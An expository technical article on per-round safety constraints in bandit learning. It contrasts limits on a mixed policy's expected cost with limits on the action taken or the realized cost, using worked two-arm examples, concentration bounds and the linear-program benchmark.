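# Per-round safety constraints in bandits: expected cost of a mixed policy versus cost of the action taken

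## What can it mean for a constraint to hold in every round?

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each of T rounds, a learner (an algorithm) picks one action from a set and receives a reward that depends partly on the action and partly on chance. The learner does not know beforehand which actions give high rewards, and it sees only the reward of the action it picked. So it has to use some rounds to try actions it knows little about, which may give low rewards. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine, and many researchers still call actions "arms" and speak of "pulling" them. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, dates the subject to a 1933 paper by Thompson.

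In many applications an action has a cost as well as a reward. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024; journal version 2025) gives several examples. A drug may relieve a symptom but cause side effects. A recommendation system may find an item that customers are very likely to click but that makes them less likely to come back. A company's app notifications may gain attention but drive some users to opt out. In each case the learner should earn as much reward as it can while keeping cost at or below a threshold, written τ (or α in some papers). Chance enters the cost of a round in two places, so it isn't obvious which quantity has to stay within the threshold.

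### The model

Each action a has a mean reward r(a) and a mean cost c(a). These are fixed numbers that the learner does not know. When it plays action Aₜ in round t, it observes a reward Rₜ and a cost Cₜ, and each of them is a mean plus noise:

Cₜ = c(Aₜ) + noise

Suppose a treatment makes 8 in 100 patients sick, and a sick patient counts as a cost of 1 and any other patient as 0. The mean cost is 0.08, although no single patient has that cost. An action is unsafe if its mean cost exceeds τ, so this treatment is safe when τ is 0.1. The learner can estimate the mean cost only by treating patients and averaging their costs, and its estimate stays rough until it has treated many of them.

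Chance enters through both the noise and the choice of action. Many bandit algorithms compute a mixed policy, πₜ, which is a probability distribution over the actions, and then draw one action from it. If the policy gives drug A probability 0.7 and drug B probability 0.3, each patient still receives only one of the two drugs.

Researchers score a learner by its regret, the expected reward it loses over all T rounds relative to a benchmark:

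regret = Σₜ (expected reward of the benchmark − expected reward of the learner's choice in round t)

The benchmark is the best policy or action that satisfies the constraint, chosen with full knowledge of every mean. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. For example, regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds is an average loss of 0.01 per round. But different constraints have different benchmarks, so two algorithms with the same regret may earn different rewards.

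A learner that knows nothing about costs at the start cannot be sure of satisfying a constraint in round 1. The usual remedy is a known safe action, which the learner knows from the start has a mean cost c₀ below τ. Pacchiano and colleagues suggest thinking of it as a company's current strategy, which is safe and performs reasonably well. The difference τ − c₀ is the safety gap.

So far the actions have had nothing to do with each other, and the learner has to try each one to learn anything about it. A linear bandit has more structure. There an action is a vector x, a list of d numbers, and its mean cost is the inner product of x with an unknown vector μ:

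⟨x, μ⟩ = x₁μ₁ + x₂μ₂ + … (one term for each of the d numbers)

The mean reward is the inner product of x with another unknown vector, θ. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, illustrate this setting with drug cocktails. The vector x lists the amount of each drug, and μ gives the harm per unit of each, such as the drop in a liver-function score. If μ were (0.02, 0.05), a cocktail with two units of the first drug and one of the second would have a mean cost of 0.09. Trying one cocktail also gives the learner information about others containing the same drugs. In a contextual bandit, the available actions can change from one round to the next, for example when a new patient arrives.

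### Three constraints on a single round

The policy constraint limits the average cost over all the draws that the mixed policy might produce:

Σₐ πₜ(a) c(a) ≤ τ in every round t

To check it, one multiplies each action's mean cost by its probability and adds up the results. This sum averages over the random choice of action Aₜ and the noise in its cost Cₜ, so whether the policy satisfies the constraint is settled before the action is drawn. The idea goes back to *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020), which states that the limit applies to the expected cost of "the constructed policy (not the pulled arm)".

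The action constraint does apply to the arm that the learner pulls:

c(Aₜ) ≤ τ in every round t

Because c is a mean, this constraint still averages over the noise in the cost, but it does not average over the random draw of the action. A learner that randomizes can therefore be certain of meeting it only if it gives every unsafe action zero probability. Two papers on linear bandits set out this requirement before the policy constraint appeared. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) restricts the learner, with high probability, to actions from a safe set that it does not fully know. *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (2019) requires the inner product of the action with an unknown vector to stay at or below a known constant in every round.

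The outcome constraint applies to the cost that the learner actually incurs:

P(Cₜ ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ in every round t

Here Cₜ includes the noise, and the formula doesn't replace the draw or the noise with an average. The number δ is the failure probability the user will tolerate in a round, say 0.05. A nonzero δ is often unavoidable, since unbounded noise can occasionally push the cost of almost any action over the threshold τ. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) imposes the constraint in a model of drug dosing where a larger dose raises both the mean cost and its spread. In that model, a dose with a mean cost below τ can still result in a cost well above τ for an individual patient.

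Whether the outcome constraint is stricter than the action constraint depends on δ. The treatment that makes 8 patients in 100 sick has a mean cost of 0.08, so it satisfies the action constraint at τ = 0.1. But those 8 patients each incur a cost of 1, so the treatment satisfies the outcome constraint only if δ is at least 0.08. In their work on linear bandits, Chen and colleagues call limits on a mean "pseudo-constraints" because individual costs can still exceed the limit. A treatment that makes 15 patients in 100 sick breaks the action constraint at the same τ but satisfies the outcome constraint if δ is 0.2.

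### Two kinds of "high probability"

δ is easy to confuse with a second small probability, the chance that misleading data cause the learner to break the constraint. Because the learner estimates costs from noisy data, theorems about these algorithms usually hold only "with high probability". That caveat applies to guarantees about the policy's expected cost as well as to guarantees about actions.

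The field's terminology makes this easy to miss. Pacchiano and colleagues label the action constraint "high probability" and the policy constraint "in expectation", but both limit a mean cost, and the guarantee that their algorithm keeps its policies within the limit also holds only with probability at least 1 − δ. The constraints differ in that only the policy constraint averages over the draw of the action. Dragazis and Pacchiano use separate symbols for two sources of uncertainty, δ for the noise in a round's cost and δ′ for errors in the estimates.

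The term "hard constraint" is also ambiguous. Genalti, Stradi and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs*, use it for a limit that must hold in every round. They clarify in a footnote that they average the cost over the randomness of both the strategy and the cost itself, so theirs is the policy constraint. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, use it for a limit on the mean cost of the action that the learner plays.

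| Paper | Its label | What must stay at or below τ | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | in expectation | mean cost, averaged over the draw | policy |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | high probability | mean cost of the action drawn | action |
| Genalti and colleagues | hard | mean cost, averaged over the draw | policy |
| Gangrade and Saligrama | hard | mean cost of the action played | action |
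| Dragazis and Pacchiano | realized cost | cost incurred, noise included | outcome |

### Limits on the total

A cumulative constraint differs from all of these because it limits the total cost over all rounds but not the cost of any single round. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) introduced a model in which each action uses up resources, each resource has a fixed budget, and play stops as soon as the total use of any resource exceeds its budget. This suits a shop selling a fixed stock to a stream of customers, where a run of quick sales does no harm in itself. It suits patients badly, because an algorithm under a cumulative limit can, as Gangrade and Saligrama describe it, "bank" the cost it saves in cautious rounds and "spend" it later on actions with high rewards. What the learner may do in a given round therefore depends on the cost of earlier rounds.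 Under the policy, action and outcome constraints it does not, so caution in one round never permits a higher cost in the next.

### An example with two arms

A small example from *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* shows how the policy constraint differs from the action constraint. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) had clinical trials in mind and objected to treating some patients with ineffective placebos and others with effective but harmful doses. Arm 1 has a mean reward of 0.5 and a mean cost of 0, while arm 2 has a mean reward of 1 and a mean cost of 1. Let τ be 0.1.

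Arm 1 is safe. If the learner knows this from the start, arm 1 can serve as the known safe action, with c₀ = 0 and a safety gap of 0.1. Arm 2 is unsafe, since its mean cost is ten times the threshold. Costs in this model lie between 0 and 1, so arm 1, with mean cost 0, always costs 0, and arm 2, with mean cost 1, always costs 1. The cost in a round is therefore random only because the arm is drawn at random.

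Now take the mixed policy that plays arm 2 one time in ten and arm 1 otherwise. Its expected cost is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

which is exactly τ. The learner can use this policy in every round and satisfy the policy constraint in every round. Yet no round ever costs 0.1. Whenever the draw produces arm 1 the cost is 0, and whenever it produces arm 2 the learner has taken an action with a mean cost of 1 and broken the action constraint. The mixed policy also earns more on average than arm 1 alone, so a learner that maximizes reward under the policy constraint has a reason to prefer it. Under the action constraint arm 2 is out of bounds altogether, and the benchmark is arm 1 in every round, with an expected reward of 0.5.

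The policy constraint is still tighter than a cumulative one. Over 1,000 rounds, a total budget of 100 would let the learner play arm 2 in each of the first 100 rounds and arm 1 from then on. The policy constraint rules out this schedule because a policy that is certain to play arm 2 has an expected cost of 1. In this example, the policy constraint caps the probability of playing arm 2 at 0.1 in every round.

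Whether the mixed policy meets the outcome constraint depends on when one computes the probability. Before the draw, the policy has a 0.9 chance of a cost at or below 0.1, so it would pass with δ = 0.1. If the draw selects arm 2, that chance becomes zero. Dragazis and Pacchiano state their safety condition for the action the learner selected, and on that reading arm 2 fails for every δ below 1.

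## What does a limit on the policy's expected cost guarantee?

Under the policy constraint, a learner may play an action with ten times the permitted mean cost, provided it does so no more than one time in ten. The constraint therefore doesn't rule out unsafe actions, but it does guarantee that the chance of a very costly action is small in each round and that the total cost over many rounds is unlikely to rise far above τT.

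### The chance of drawing a costly action

Suppose costs are never negative, and let p be the probability that the policy draws an action with a mean cost of at least c. These actions contribute at least p × c to the policy's expected cost, and all the others contribute at least 0. Since the expected cost is at most τ,

p × c ≤ τ, and so p ≤ τ/c

By Markov's inequality, a limit τ on the policy's expected cost also limits the probability that it plays a high-cost action. With τ = 0.1, an action with a mean cost of 1 can have a probability of at most 0.1, and actions with mean costs of 0.5 or more can have a combined probability of at most 0.2. The bound is weak for actions only slightly over the threshold. An action with a mean cost of 0.11 can have a probability of about 0.91, as long as the policy otherwise plays an action with zero cost.

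A policy can meet a limit on expected cost and still usually play an arm whose mean cost is above that limit. In a simulation in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the higher-reward arm of two has a mean cost above the limit, and the best policy plays it with probability 0.75. The baseline policy, which the learner uses to start exploring, plays it half the time. Markov's inequality implies that the arm's mean cost is at most a third above the limit, since 1/0.75 is about 1.33.

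The bound depends on costs being nonnegative. *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2021) allows costs between −1 and 1 and sets the limit at 0. A policy can then meet the limit by playing an action with a mean cost of 1 and an action with a mean cost of −1 with equal probability.

With a single cost, the policy constraint also ensures that the policy gives some probability to a safe action, because an average cannot be lower than every value in it. With several costs, a policy can satisfy the constraint without giving any probability to a safe action. Suppose action A has mean costs of 0.2 and 0, action B has mean costs of 0 and 0.2, and the limit on each cost is 0.1. An even mixture of A and B has an expected value of 0.1 for each cost and so satisfies both limits, but every action the learner takes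 breaks one of them. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) notes that a mixed policy may be feasible when no single action is.

### The total over many rounds

To bound the total, compare the mean cost of the action drawn in round t with the expected cost of the policy it came from:

Dₜ = c(Aₜ) − Σₐ πₜ(a) c(a)

The learner may base its policy on everything it has seen so far. But once it has fixed the policy, Dₜ averages zero over the draw. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the possible values of Dₜ span a range no wider than 1. For a sum of T terms like this, the Hoeffding-Azuma inequality states that

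P(D₁ + … + D_T ≥ s) ≤ exp(−2s²/T)

The proof applies Markov's inequality again, this time to exp(λ∑Dₜ) for any λ > 0. By Hoeffding's lemma, the average of exp(λDₜ) is at most exp(λ²/8) in each round, so the average of the product over T rounds is at most exp(λ²T/8). The chance that the sum reaches s is then at most exp(λ²T/8 − λs), which is smallest when λ = 4s/T.

Now set exp(−2s²/T) equal to δ and solve for s, which gives s = √(T ln(1/δ)/2). The expected costs of the policies add up to at most τT. So, with probability at least 1 − δ,

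c(A₁) + … + c(A_T) ≤ τT + √(T ln(1/δ)/2)

For τ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 rounds, the right-hand side is 100 + 38.7, an average of about 0.139 per round. For 100,000 rounds it is 10,000 + 387, or about 0.104 per round. The second term, which allows for bad luck, grows only with the square root of T, so it adds less to the average as T increases. Conversely, if the policy's expected cost is exactly τ in every round, then with the same probability the total is at least τT minus that term, so the average cost is unlikely to stay far below τ over many rounds.

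All of this relies on a fresh draw in every round. A learner could instead toss one weighted coin before round 1 and, with probability 0.1, play an arm with a mean cost of 1 in all 1,000 rounds. Averaged over the toss, each round has an expected cost of 0.1, but one run in ten has a total cost of 1,000. The policy constraint rules this out because it applies to the policy given everything that has already happened, including the coin toss.

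### How often the unsafe arm comes up

In the two-arm example from the previous section, the mixed policy plays arm 2, the unsafe arm, with probability 0.1 in every round. Over 1,000 rounds, the expected number of unsafe plays is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. The draws are independent, so the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5. Most runs therefore have between 80 and 120 unsafe plays.

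The first unsafe play usually comes early. The chance of no unsafe play in n rounds is 0.9ⁿ, which drops below one half at round 7 and below 1% at round 44. For all 1,000 rounds, it is about 2 in 10⁴⁶.

A lower threshold makes unsafe plays less frequent but doesn't prevent them. With τ = 0.01 and the same two arms, the learner can still play arm 2 about ten times in 1,000 rounds, and the chance of no unsafe play falls below 1% at round 459. Keeping the chance of even one unsafe play in 1,000 rounds to about 5% requires a τ near 0.00005, and a longer run requires a lower τ.

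Chen and colleagues object to the policy constraint on these grounds. They call it only "ostensibly constrained at each round", because a learner with low regret must keep playing the unsafe arm at a steady rate. (The best mixed policy in this example uses arm 2 as often as the constraint allows.)

*Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2025) describes a clinical trial in which the cost is 1 if a patient has an adverse event and 0 otherwise. The policy constraint then limits each patient's chance of an adverse event, judged before the treatment is drawn, to at most τ. A patient with a one-in-ten chance of being assigned a treatment that always does harm faces the same risk as one who is certain to get a treatment that harms one patient in ten. The two cases differ after the draw, when a doctor in the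 first case may have to give the treatment that always does harm. The policy constraint is too weak if someone has to justify each treatment as it is given.

### Saving up for a burst of unsafe plays

A cumulative constraint allows the same number of unsafe plays in the long run, but it lets the learner choose when they happen. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (Elumar, Tekin and Yağan, 2025) studies a stricter version in which the total cost incurred must stay within the budget after every round. With a budget of 0.1 per round, the total after t rounds may be at most 0.1t. This prevents the learner from exceeding the budget early on, but it can still skip rounds to save budget for later.

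*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes the same kind of saving for rewards. The learner must always have earned at least a fixed share, say 90%, of what a default arm would have earned. Each play of the default arm adds to a surplus that the learner can risk on other arms. If the default arm has a mean reward of 0.5, nine plays of it build enough surplus for one play of an arm that earns nothing.

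The table applies three limits to four ways of playing the two-arm example for 1,000 rounds, with τ = 0.1.

| How the learner plays | Total cost at most 100 | Total after t rounds at most 0.1t | Policy constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 2 for 100 rounds, then arm 1 | met | broken | broken |
| Arm 1 for 900 rounds, then arm 2 | met | met | broken |
| Arm 2 in every tenth round | met | met | broken |
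| Arm 2 with probability 0.1 in every round | met in just over half of runs | met in about 4% of runs | met |

The last two rows have the same rate of unsafe plays, but the fixed schedule breaks the policy constraint in round 10, when the learner is certain to play arm 2. Random timing satisfies the constraint because each round's average includes the safe arm the learner might have drawn. The policy constraint thus lets a safe draw that could have happened offset an unsafe play in the same round, whereas a cumulative constraint offsets unsafe plays with safe plays that happened in other rounds.

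The policy constraint spreads the risk evenly across rounds and forbids bursts, but the total incurred cost can still exceed 100 by chance. A strict budget on incurred cost would prevent that, so the policy constraint isn't simply a stricter version of such a budget.

Saving the budget for a burst of unsafe plays does not increase the learner's expected reward, either. Elumar and colleagues measure regret against the best fixed mixed policy whose expected cost is within the limit, and they cite an earlier proof that no strategy with a fixed total budget has a higher expected reward than that policy. In the two-arm example, a burst of 100 unsafe plays and a steady rate of one in ten both have an expected reward of 550.

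### Confidence in the policy and the chance of an unsafe draw

So far we have assumed that the policy's true expected cost is at most τ. When the learner has to estimate costs, it can guarantee this only with probability at least 1 − δ. Pacchiano and colleagues give a guarantee of this kind that covers all rounds at once.

Suppose δ = 0.01. Then in at least 99% of runs, the policy constraint holds in every round. Even in those runs, the learner may draw an unsafe action in any round, with a probability of up to 0.1 for an action like arm 2. A learner that knew every mean cost from the start could still expect 100 unsafe plays in 1,000 rounds. These plays come from the policy's random draw rather than from estimation error, so more data would not prevent them.

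This is why the phrase "with 99% probability" can mean very different things. Attached to an action constraint, it means that in 99% of runs the learner takes no unsafe action in any round. Attached to a policy constraint, it is compatible with unsafe actions in every one of those runs. (Neither statement covers noise in the cost itself.)

The bound of 138.7 on the total cost over 1,000 rounds applies only when all the policies are feasible and the draws stay within the Hoeffding-Azuma allowance. If the first condition holds with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.95, both hold with probability at least 0.94. The theorem gives no guarantee for runs where either condition fails. Liu and colleagues criticize earlier work for this gap, saying it is unclear how often the learner breaks the constraint when the estimates fail.

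### Averages over contexts and over runs

Liu and colleagues call the action constraint an "anytime action constraint" and the policy constraint an "anytime policy constraint", where "anytime" means "in every round".

Liu and colleagues use a third constraint, the "anytime cumulative constraint", under which the expected total cost must be within the limit after every round. A learner that meets the policy constraint also meets this one, because the expected total is the sum of the expected costs of the rounds so far. The reverse does not hold, because a learner can stay below the per-round limit in early rounds and exceed it later. Liu and colleagues consider this constraint closest to the policy constraint because the average cost of a policy approaches its mean when the learner uses it for many rounds.

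In a contextual bandit, each round begins with a context, such as a new patient's medical record. The policy constraint holds the context fixed, whereas Liu and colleagues treat it as random, so their constraint also averages the cost over contexts. The benchmark in their regret bound likewise weights the cost in each context by how often that context occurs.

Suppose half of all patients have weak kidneys, τ is 0.1, and the policy has an expected cost of 0.2 for these patients and 0 for everyone else. The average over patients is 0.1, so the policy meets the limit, but every patient with weak kidneys faces twice the permitted expected cost. Hu and colleagues rule this out by requiring an expected cost of at most τ in every context. This expected cost is still an average over the policy's random choice of action, and they state that an individual action may exceed the threshold.

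A constraint can also average over whole runs. Wu and colleagues consider two forms of their reward constraint, one that holds with high probability and one that holds "in expectation". Their expectation covers the entire history of learning, so runs that go well can make up for runs that go badly. Pacchiano and colleagues also write "in expectation", but they average over the draw in one round, with the history fixed. The learner that tosses a single coin before round 1 would satisfy a limit on the average over whole runs but violate a limit on each round's average given the history.

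### "Hard", "per-round" and "anytime"

*Replicable Constrained Bandits* (Bollini, Genalti and colleagues, 2026) presents algorithms that make the same decisions when someone repeats an experiment. It distinguishes "soft" from "hard" constraints, and under a hard constraint the learner must satisfy the limit in every round with high probability. As in the earlier paper by Genalti and colleagues, the limit applies to the mixed policy's expected cost, so the action drawn may still exceed it. The repeated experiment uses the same source of random numbers as the first, so it will probably repeat the same unsafe actions in the same rounds.

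Their soft setting allows some policies to exceed the limit and adds up the excesses. Rounds below the limit count as zero, so they cannot offset the excesses in other rounds. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) uses the same kind of sum but calls it "hard constraint violation".

In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Zuo and Stradi (2026) use the term "hard constraint" for a limit on the expected cost of every episode, where an episode consists of several actions. One algorithm they analyze chooses at random between a known safe policy and a new policy not yet shown to be safe, then follows that policy until the episode ends. The new policy's expected cost may exceed the limit, but the constraint still holds because it applies to the average over both possible choices, weighted by their probabilities.

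*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) uses a much stricter limit than one on the policy's expected cost. The limit applies to each action together with the situation it leads to. An action counts as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to a violation.

The term "per-round" is no clearer. In the simulation where the best policy plays the over-limit arm three times in four, the limit is called a "per-round budget constraint". *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) uses the similar term "per-step" for a requirement that every action with positive probability must be safe, and it explicitly rejects mixing a safe action with an unsafe one to lower the average.

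Papers also use "anytime" in different ways. Liu and colleagues' anytime policy constraint applies to each round's policy separately, regardless of past rounds. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the learner must track the cost it has accumulated so far, and a policy that is optimal under an expected-cost limit can violate the anytime limit by an arbitrary amount. If a paper's constraint formula multiplies the costs by the action probabilities πₜ(a), the limit applies to the policy, whatever the paper calls it.

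## Why does the best mixed policy use unsafe actions?

In the two-arm example, even a learner that knows every mean reward and cost keeps playing the unsafe arm, because this earns the most reward the policy constraint allows.

### The benchmark as a linear program

For a bandit with a finite number of arms, the benchmark under the policy constraint is the distribution π that solves this problem:

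maximize Σₐ π(a) r(a)

subject to Σₐ π(a) c(a) ≤ τ, with Σₐ π(a) = 1 and every π(a) ≥ 0

This is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to maximize and the constraints are all weighted sums of the probabilities. It has no separate rule for arms with a mean cost above τ. An unsafe arm uses more of the permitted average cost than a safe one, and it belongs in the solution if it brings enough reward for the cost it adds.

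The best mixed policy may use an unsafe arm even when the learner knows every arm's cost. Burnetas, Kanavetas and Katehakis (2015), in *Asymptotically Optimal Multi-Armed Bandit Policies under a Cost Constraint*, study the same program in this setting, where only the rewards have to be learned, and the best policy may still pair an arm at or below the limit with one above it.

We can plot each arm as a point, with its mean cost on the horizontal axis and its mean reward on the vertical axis. A policy that mixes two arms lies on the straight line between their points, and the mixed policies together fill the polygon whose corners are the outermost arms. The threshold is a vertical line at cost τ, and the policy constraint rules out everything to the right of it. The best policy is the highest point that remains. If the polygon's highest corner lies to the right of the line, the best policy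 is where the line crosses the polygon's upper boundary. Unless the line passes through a corner, that point is on an edge between a safe arm on the left and an unsafe arm on the right, so the best policy mixes the two.

The best mixed policy never needs more than two arms. Suppose a policy uses three arms, with mean costs of 0, 0.1 and 1. We can move 0.01 of probability away from the middle arm, giving 0.009 to the arm with cost 0 and 0.001 to the arm with cost 1. The expected cost stays the same, since 0.001 × 1 = 0.01 × 0.1. If this shift doesn't lower the expected reward, we can repeat it until the middle arm has no probability left. If it does, we can shift the other way until one of the outer arms has none left. Either way, the policy uses one fewer arm and its expected reward is no lower. Such a shift exists for any three arms, because there are three probabilities to adjust and only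 two quantities to hold fixed, the total probability and the expected cost.

With m constraints there are m + 1 equations, so we can remove arms by the same argument until at most m + 1 remain. Pacchiano and colleagues state this bound and leave the proof to the reader. *Pure Exploration for Constrained Best Mixed Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget* (Tang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact count for problems where the solution is unique and tiny changes in the costs don't alter which arms it uses. For these problems, the number of arms used plus the number of constraints that don't bind equals m + 1. For example, if only one of three cost constraints binds, the best policy uses two arms.

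### When the pair includes an unsafe arm

If the arm with the highest mean reward is safe, the best policy is to play it in every round. Now suppose that it is unsafe and that no safe arm matches its reward. A policy with an expected cost below τ can't be the best one, because it could move a little probability to the highest-reward arm, earn more and still stay within the limit. So the best policy has an expected cost of exactly τ. Two arms with different mean costs can average τ only if one of them costs less than τ and the other costs more. If their mean costs are c₁ and c₂, the unsafe arm gets probability

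p = (τ − c₁) / (c₂ − c₁)

In the two-arm example, the best mixed policy plays the unsafe arm with probability (0.1 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.1. It earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55 per round, compared with 0.5 for arm 1, the best safe arm.

To confirm that no feasible policy earns more, put a price λ on cost. Give each arm a score equal to its mean reward plus λ times the amount by which its cost falls short of τ. (For an arm above τ, this means subtracting λ times the excess.) A feasible policy has an average cost of at most τ, so its average score is at least as high as its reward. With λ = 0.5, the scores are

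arm 1: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

arm 2: 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55

Every mixture of the two arms therefore has a score of 0.55, and no feasible policy can earn more. The price also gives the value of a looser threshold, so raising τ from 0.10 to 0.11 adds 0.005 to the best reward per round. Pacchiano and colleagues use the same kind of price to prove that two arms are enough.

How often the best policy plays an unsafe arm depends on the other available arms. The table shows the example with a third arm added and τ still at 0.1.

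| Third arm | Best mixed policy | Its reward per round | Reward of best safe arm | Expected unsafe plays in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | arm 1, with arm 2 one time in ten | 0.55 | 0.5 | 100 |
| cost 0.08, reward 0.6 | third arm, with arm 2 about 2% of the time | 0.609 | 0.6 | 22 |
| cost 0.1, reward 0.6 | third arm only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| cost 0.1, reward 0.52 | arm 1, with arm 2 one time in ten | 0.55 | 0.52 | 100 |

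A good safe arm with a cost of 0.08 reduces unsafe play a lot but doesn't end it, because the policy can still raise its average cost by 0.02 before reaching τ. Unsafe play stops only when a sufficiently good arm costs exactly τ. Pacchiano and colleagues overlook this case when they describe the solution as either the highest-reward arm, if it is feasible, or a strict mixture of two arms.

A small change in the third arm's cost would remove this exception. If the third arm in that row cost 0.099, the best policy would play arm 2 about once in 900 rounds. If it cost 0.101, the third arm would itself be unsafe, and the best policy would play it 99% of the time and arm 1 otherwise.

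In the last row, the best policy plays an unsafe arm only because a safe arm is available. Without arm 1, only arm 2 and the third arm remain. The third arm uses up the whole limit, so a feasible policy can't give arm 2 any probability, and the best policy makes no unsafe plays. Arm 1 has zero cost and earns less than the third arm, yet adding it makes the best policy drop the third arm and play arm 2 one time in ten, which is 100 unsafe plays in 1,000 rounds. Tang and colleagues make the general point that adding a known arm can bring other arms into the best mixture.

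A safe policy and an unsafe one can have the same expected reward. Chen and colleagues simulated four arms with mean rewards of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, mean costs equal to the rewards, and a cost limit of 0.5. Always playing the third arm earns 0.5 per round on average. Splitting the rounds equally between the second arm and the fourth, which is unsafe, earns the same, so both policies have the same regret against the mixed benchmark. They ran two algorithms designed for limits on averages, with 100 trials of 50,000 rounds each. The algorithms settled on one policy or the other essentially at random, and the average number of unsafe plays grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

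### Low regret requires unsafe plays

Go back to the original two arms, and let N be the expected number of times an algorithm plays arm 2 in T rounds. Each play of arm 2 earns 0.5 more than a play of arm 1, so the algorithm's expected total reward is 0.5T + 0.5N. The mixed benchmark earns 0.55T. The algorithm's expected regret R is the difference:

R = 0.55T − (0.5T + 0.5N) = 0.05T − 0.5N

An algorithm that never plays arm 2 has N = 0, so its regret is 0.05T, or 500 over 10,000 rounds. Its average regret per round stays at 0.05, so by the usual standard it has failed to learn, even if its estimate of every mean is exact and it always plays the best safe arm.

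Solving the equation for N gives N = 0.1T − 2R, so in this example lower regret means more unsafe plays. An algorithm with an expected regret of at most R must play arm 2 at least 0.1T − 2R times in expectation. With a regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds, that is at least 800 unsafe plays, and with a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds, at least 98,000. The policy constraint also caps the expected number at 0.1T, so as the average regret per round approaches zero, the rate of unsafe plays approaches one in ten.

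The conflict isn't special to these two arms. Suppose the best mixed policy earns v per round, the best safe arm earns s, and no mean reward exceeds 1. A safe play then earns at most s on average and an unsafe play at most 1, so N unsafe plays bring the expected total to at most sT + (1 − s)N. An algorithm with regret R earns vT − R, and therefore

N ≥ ((v − s)T − R) / (1 − s)

When v is greater than s, no algorithm can make both its average regret against the mixed benchmark and its rate of unsafe plays shrink to zero. More data can't help, because the same limit applies even to a learner that knows the true rewards and costs.

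Burnetas and colleagues derive a formula that splits the regret into two terms. The first comes from playing arms that don't belong in the best mixture. The second is the price λ times the amount by which the expected total cost falls short of the limit, so keeping costs below the limit adds to the regret. With only two arms, both of which belong in the mixture, the first term is zero and the formula becomes R = 0.5 × (0.1T − N), the same equation as before.

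Arm 2 enters the solution because costs are averaged, whether over possible draws or over rounds, so removing the random draw doesn't remove the unsafe plays. Burnetas and colleagues require the average cost so far to stay within the limit after every round, and a run of unlucky draws could break that rule. For a learner that knows all the means, they therefore replace the draw with a repeating schedule that uses each arm in the same proportion (this works when the costs are rational numbers). In the two-arm example, the schedule plays arm 2 every tenth round, so unsafe plays are as frequent as with the random draw.

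### The objection: safe only in aggregate

Chen and colleagues object that the best policy under this constraint is "only safe in aggregate". They see the same fault in a limit on total cost, because in both cases the benchmark plays the unsafe arm at a steady rate and a learner with low regret must too. They argue that in clinical trials "it does no good to alternate" between ineffective placebos and effective but harmful doses. Giving one patient a placebo does not protect another patient who receives the harmful dose.

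Chen and colleagues also tested whether algorithms designed for averages behave well when the best policy is safe. In a second simulation, they raised the third arm's reward from 0.5 to 0.6, so that playing it alone is the best policy. The two algorithms still played unsafe arms at least 8,000 times in 50,000 rounds, compared with about 550 times for their own method. These plays can't be due to the benchmark, which is now entirely safe. Chen and colleagues attribute them to exploration, because an algorithm that searches over all mixtures has far more options to rule out than one that compares single arms. That is a fair criticism of the algorithms, but separate from the objection to the benchmark.

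### The reply: strict constraints give up too much reward

In 2020, before the objection to averaging was raised, Pacchiano and colleagues argued that applying the limit to the policy instead of each action allows a larger expected reward. In their journal paper, they repeat that limiting each action leads to "overly conservative strategies" in many problems, and they describe a limit on the average as a common way to balance reward against cost. They also point out that when the arms are unrelated, a learner that must keep every action safe has no safe way to try an arm whose cost it doesn't know.

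The reward lost under the stricter constraint depends on the arms. If arm 2 had a mean cost of 0.11 instead of 1, the best mixed policy would play it 91% of the time and earn about 0.95 per round, while the action constraint would still limit the learner to 0.5. Losing that much reward to avoid exceeding τ by 0.01 looks overly conservative, but the example supports raising the threshold as much as it supports averaging. Someone who considers a mean cost of 0.11 tolerable could raise τ to 0.11, keep the action constraint and earn 1 per round.

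The objection is strongest for the original arm 2. No small change to the threshold would permit this arm on its own, so averaging is the only way to use it. Averaging gains just 0.05 per round, by exposing one patient in ten to a treatment with ten times the permitted cost.

### Which costs can be averaged?

Averaging counts one certain cost of 1 the same as ten costs of 0.1. Suppose there is also a milder unsafe arm, with a mean cost of 0.2 and a mean reward of 0.59. Playing it half the time and arm 1 the other half gives an expected cost of 0.1 and an expected reward of 0.545 per round. That reward is slightly less than the 0.55 from playing arm 2 one time in ten, so the linear program's solution uses arm 2, despite its cost of 1. The cost of the worst action affects the solution only through the average.

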